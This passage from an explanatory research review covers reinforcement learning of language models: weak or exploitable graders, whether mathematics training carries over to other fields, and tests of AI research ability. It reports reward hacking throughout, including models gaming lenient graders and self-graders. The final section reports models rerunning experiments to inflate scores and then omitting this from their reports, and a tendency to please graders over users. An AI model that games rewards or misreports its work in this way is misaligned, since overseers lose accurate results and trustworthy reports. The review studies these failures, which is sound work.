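*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many graders, including the one Su and colleagues released, can accept meaningless answers even when given a reference answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly passed such answers 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers.

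A grader that does well on a fixed test can still fail when used to train a model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a grader fine-tuned to mark mathematics did well on tests, but after about 450 training steps its rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, which served as an independent check. Training then collapsed. It remained stable with a simple rule and with the same grader before fine-tuning.

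Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a grader to find out how a model discovers such weaknesses (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). One version gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In six of eight settings, the model began exploiting the bias during the run, anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers.

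### Stronger graders and incomplete rubrics

A better grader is the most obvious remedy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the model had just begun to pass and had three frontier models from different companies check them. The table shows the share of these new passes that all three rejected:

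| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger grader it kept improving. The most common grading mistake, at 36% of cases, was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did with answer A. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so some of their gains may come from lenient grading, although the early improvement on HealthBench suggests that training with even a weak grader can be useful.

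Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the rubric. This resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models gave their highest scores, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end.

A perfect grader would not help if the rubric left out something important. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to write long answers with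 more claims, some of them wrong.

The frontier models' overall preferences are not a perfect standard either, and scores on the doctors' criteria in HealthBench did improve. But those criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include. Adding more penalties may not be enough, because models are poor at predicting mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score did not change.

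### Recognising answers better than the grader's own

A grader may be unable to recognise an answer that is better than any it could write. In *Checking the Checkers*, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, which are the ones a model has most to learn from, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

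Grading these answers is hardest when a model grades itself. Dash and colleagues found no improvement when the grader was a fixed copy of the starting model. When the grader changed along with the model, the model learned to approve nearly everything, and its true score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They prevented this by training the model on verdicts known to be correct and penalising it for approving failed answers. The score then rose to 77.0%, but the method partly relied on correct verdicts from outside the model.

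A model can surpass its grader when the grader has outside information, such as reference answers or experimental results. Su and colleagues' trained model answered 31.2% of the university questions correctly, compared with 22.6% for the model ten times larger that was used to train the grader. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the larger model had no practice on these examinations. Lin and colleagues' result is more convincing. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals improved standard language models by an average of 6.5 thousandths of a bit per byte, or 6.2 when it had 300 experimental records to consult, while the model trained on its predictions achieved 17.1. GPT-6 Sol was right about only two pairs in three, but that was good enough because real experiments kept correcting it. None of these studies shows a model surpassing its grader on work such as a new legal theory or a novel, where there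 is neither a reference answer nor an experiment to correct the grader.

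## Does training on mathematics and code carry over to other fields?

Much legal, medical and scientific work has neither a reference answer nor a quick experiment against which to check a grader's judgments. Training on mathematics and code could still help in these fields if it made a model better at reasoning in general. For example, a model that has learned to check each line of a calculation might also check each step of a diagnosis.

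### Transfer and extension

Training a model on legal questions extends the method to law and requires some way to grade legal answers. If training it only on mathematics improves its legal answers, that is transfer, which requires no legal grader. Su and colleagues extended the method by training on examination questions in law and medicine. PertMind's success at biological tasks it was not trained on was transfer, but only from one part of biology to another.

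General-Reasoner, a large 2025 project, extended training with automatic checking beyond mathematics and code. Its developers collected 230,000 questions with reference answers from the web, mostly in science and engineering, with smaller shares from business, economics and history. A model with 1.5 billion parameters compared each attempt with the reference answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for training a 4-billion-parameter model this way at about 1,500 GPU-hours. If such a model gets better at economics, the economics questions may be the reason, so the improvement is not evidence of transfer from mathematics and code.

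To measure transfer, researchers have to train a model on one field and test it on others.

### Practising mathematics and imitating it

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks, and some had got worse. The training method predicted these changes better than the model's size or design did. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

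These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's long solutions, using only those with the right final answer. They trained another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding it for each right answer.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
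|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

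The two copies did about equally well in mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities and RL damaged none of those tested. A likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it mostly reinforces what the model could already write, whereas imitation pulls the model towards another model's text. In line with this, the RL copy's token probabilities stayed much closer to the original's, and the tokens that changed most were logical words such as "But" and "So". Changes in the models' internal activations fit this explanation less well. On tests that need little reasoning, activations shifted almost as much after RL as after imitation (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' scale), although the scores moved in opposite directions.

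Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

The RL copy's index was 29.3 for the tests that need little reasoning. Most of that comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. CoQA consists of simple questions about a passage, so a score of 10% probably means the base model often failed to give a usable answer, and RL may mostly have trained it to give one. The experiment is good evidence that RL does less damage than imitation, but weaker evidence that the model learned much about conversation from mathematics.

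### Tests that depend on knowledge

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) concentrated on fields that require extensive knowledge as well as reasoning. They compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks, five of which covered medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge benchmarks.

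These averages hide large differences between models. The *Absolute Zero* models practised on programming puzzles they wrote themselves. One with 7 billion parameters gained 30.1 points in programming but lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25.0 points in programming and 24.3 elsewhere.

For a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and also improved at programming, but got worse on the knowledge tests. Its scores outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points on average. The copy trained on programming also got worse on the knowledge tests. So did the copy trained on knowledge questions, although it improved at mathematics.

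Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence. Missing knowledge is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for part of the result, since a model cannot apply a statute it does not know and training on algebra will not teach it the statute.

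Some of the knowledge scores are also hard to interpret. Before RL, one Llama model scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers, where guessing would give about 33%. The grading program must have been unable to use most of the model's answers, so changes in such a score are weak evidence about medical reasoning.

The result also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, whereas the other model got worse outside mathematics. A developer hoping for transfer would care more about that difference than about the finding Hu and colleagues emphasise, which is that the change in mathematics was about five points higher than the change elsewhere for both models.

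### Fields that need their own practice

A field can require strict logic and still gain little from training on mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a training set called Guru that covers six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which a model works out what a program does without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each field separately, and on all six sets combined (18,000 examples).

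Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other fields. They improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training on the same field. Within mathematics and programming, training on other fields raised scores much more on easier tests than on AIME and other hard tests. The model trained on all the fields usually matched or beat the models trained on a single field, although it also had six times as many examples.

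Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. Base models are pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL can bring out abilities they already have in those fields. Their pretraining data includes far less about logic grids, so they have to learn to solve them from practice. This is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much text about each field Qwen's pretraining included.

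The most striking difference is on zebra puzzles, in which a set of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house and what pet they keep. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematics, scored 1.0%, and General-Reasoner scored 0.07%. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model, whose training included zebra puzzles, scored 39.4% and kept its lead over its base model in pass@k. The other two models' scores are suspiciously low for a test that gives partial credit, so they may have had trouble with the answer format. Still, a 32-billion-parameter model that is much stronger at mathematics scored only 0.5%.

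Training for the highest mathematics score can reduce transfer to other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The hard problems raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers who select hard problems should therefore also test the model's other skills.

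### Separating the questions from the reward

When RL on mathematics improves a model's programming, the gain may come from RL in general rather than from the mathematics. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the questions and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, General-Reasoner's web questions, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model, which scored the whole reply without a reference.

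The last two columns of the table show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to one from an older version of GPT-4, with some adjustments to the scoring.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
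| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved programming barely more than training on chat did. HumanEval scores rose by 24.4 points after mathematics training and by 23.8 points after chat training, a difference of one task out of 164. Chat training also nearly matched mathematics training on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Mathematics training did slightly better on the harder AIME problems.

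The gains in mathematics came mainly from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues examined four runs and found that the share of MATH-500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while formatting errors were rare even before training. They suggest that the reward model may have learned from people's preferences to recognise correct reasoning.

Whether the models became better programmers is less clear. The copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored only 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the data and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings mostly to how quickly each model learns the response format. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9%, below the 4-billion-parameter model's 58.5%, and reached 87.2% after mathematics training. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so a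 good part of its gain probably came from learning to present its code properly.

Both the prompts and the reward affected how much training improved conversation. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 points for chat training. Adding more verifiable questions did not bring the score up to the level of chat training. General-Reasoner used 46 times as many prompts and scored 30.3%. The reward model helped only a little on mathematics problems, where replies differ mainly in whether they are right, and much more on prompts where replies can vary in quality.

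The chat-trained model led the mathematics-trained model by 77.0% to 62.8% even after Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting. The adjustment matters because judge models can favour long or heavily formatted answers, and the chat-trained model wrote longer replies. A second judge gave both models much lower scores but ranked them in the same order. The runs lasted only 60 updates, which left little time for a model to learn to exploit the reward model, so a longer run might have been less successful.

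Developers can combine the two kinds of training. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model scoring both, reached 78.6% on MATH-500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model produced 83.2% and 48.8%, but took twice as much training.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares what happened outside the field each model had practised:

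| Study | Starting model | RL training | Clear gains elsewhere | Little gain, or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Science, programming, planning, conversation | Medicine, following instructions |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics problems | Programming | Medicine, law, finance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 3,000 examples from one field | Mathematics, programming, science | Logic, simulation, tables |
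| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 mathematics problems | Programming, conversation | Science |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5,000 mathematics problems | None | Programming, conversation |

Differences between the starting models probably explain more of the disagreement than anything else. Base models are trained to continue text and often answer questions badly, so almost any RL improves them at almost everything. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by contrast, had already been trained to follow instructions. When Yin and colleagues trained it on mathematics with the same recipe, its HumanEval score rose only from 54.9% to 56.7%, or three tasks, and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. It also gained only 3.2 points on MATH-500, so less improvement could have transferred. Hu and colleagues' main model had also already been trained to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

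Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, whose pretraining data seems to have included a great deal of mathematics. Shao and colleagues raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by more than 20 points by training it with random rewards. If the mathematical ability a Qwen model already has is that easy to bring out, a higher mathematics score after training on another subject is poor evidence that the model learned any mathematics from that training.

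Three of the studies reached different conclusions, but in all three, performance in mathematics improved after training on something else: knowledge questions in Hu and colleagues' study, chat requests in Yin and colleagues', and other fields in Cheng and colleagues'. A fair test of transfer from mathematics therefore needs a comparison model that has had the same amount of RL on an unrelated subject. For programming, Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model comes close, although about a quarter of its prompts concerned technology and computing. Training on mathematics improved programming hardly any more than training on chat did.

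How well training carries over may also depend on model size. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the field they were trained in than elsewhere, but could not test whether this continues at the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

### Biology and medicine

The most relevant results for biology, where checking is slow, come from science and medical tests, and they are mixed. After RL on mathematics, Huan and colleagues' model gained 15.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, but only 2.6 points on medical questions. Yin and colleagues' smaller Qwen model scored 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond both before and after mathematics training. Their Llama model rose from 10.1% to 19.2%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

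GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, too few to detect modest changes, and two runs of one of Yin and colleagues' recipes differed by four points. Exams like these also test biology that people already understand. Careful reasoning could help a model combine known facts about a gene or rule out an inconsistent explanation, but it cannot replace missing measurements. Practice on recorded experiments improved PertMind at new biological tasks, but none of these studies shows that training on mathematics does the same.

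### Leading models

Claude, GPT and Gemini models are good at far more than mathematics and code, but their developers do not disclose enough about training to show whether this breadth comes from transfer from those two fields. It could also come from better pretraining, practice in many fields, reward models, rubrics or imitation of other models. Even DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on tasks outside mathematics and code. To isolate transfer, a company would have to train copies of a large base model on different fields with the same amount of computing and publish the results.

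AI research is a useful field for testing the limits of these models' abilities. It relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so skills in both should carry over easily, but it also includes work that is hard to check, such as choosing a promising idea.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

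Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had evidently learned about the human method in training but still did not match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when it was given the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty. This was one task with a few models, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar outcome. AI agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

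### Judging research and running it

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. Each of 92 questions gives two proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

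With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this figure by having researchers discuss their disagreements, and by keeping only confident judgements and pairs with clearly different scores.

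Some of the models' difficulty may also come from how they compared the proposals. On 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different problems, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same problem. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such cases models pay too much attention to how closely a proposal answers the question, which better instructions might correct.

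Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight problems in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. If the best human attempt needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

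Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled roughly every three months. The doubling time was 14.6 months when measured by final scores alone, which don't reflect how quickly a model reached them.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback. The model received a score after each experiment and could correct a bad idea, whereas *TASTE* gives a model no results to learn from. The contrast fits the view that models are strongest where their work can be checked quickly, even within a single profession. But *TasteVal* measures what worked, while *TASTE* measures what experts expected to work, so a model with unusual but good judgement could do badly on *TASTE*.

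### The spread of reward-seeking

Training can also spread habits that developers do not want. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Owen and Bye report that both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final account mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Reward hacking is not inevitable, since Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the official results of the current leading models they tested.

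The behaviour resembles the reward hacking that developers see in programming tasks, but this does not show that the models learned it there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives more direct evidence that RL can teach a general tendency to please the grader. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

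Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, propose a mathematical framework for why traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. For example, if a run consists of a million attempts at the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task could earn rewards throughout the run. If the attempts are spread equally over 100 kinds of task, the trick could help in only 10,000 of them, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all million.

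By the same reasoning, varied training could spread useful general habits, such as checking one's work, as well as the habit of pleasing the grader. This complicates the obvious remedy for weak transfer, adding more fields to the training, as Cheng and colleagues did. The added fields often have only a soft verifier, which makes more mistakes for a model that has learned to please its grader to exploit. Developers could measure the risk by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on mathematics alone and one on many fields, and applying Højmark and colleagues' test to both.
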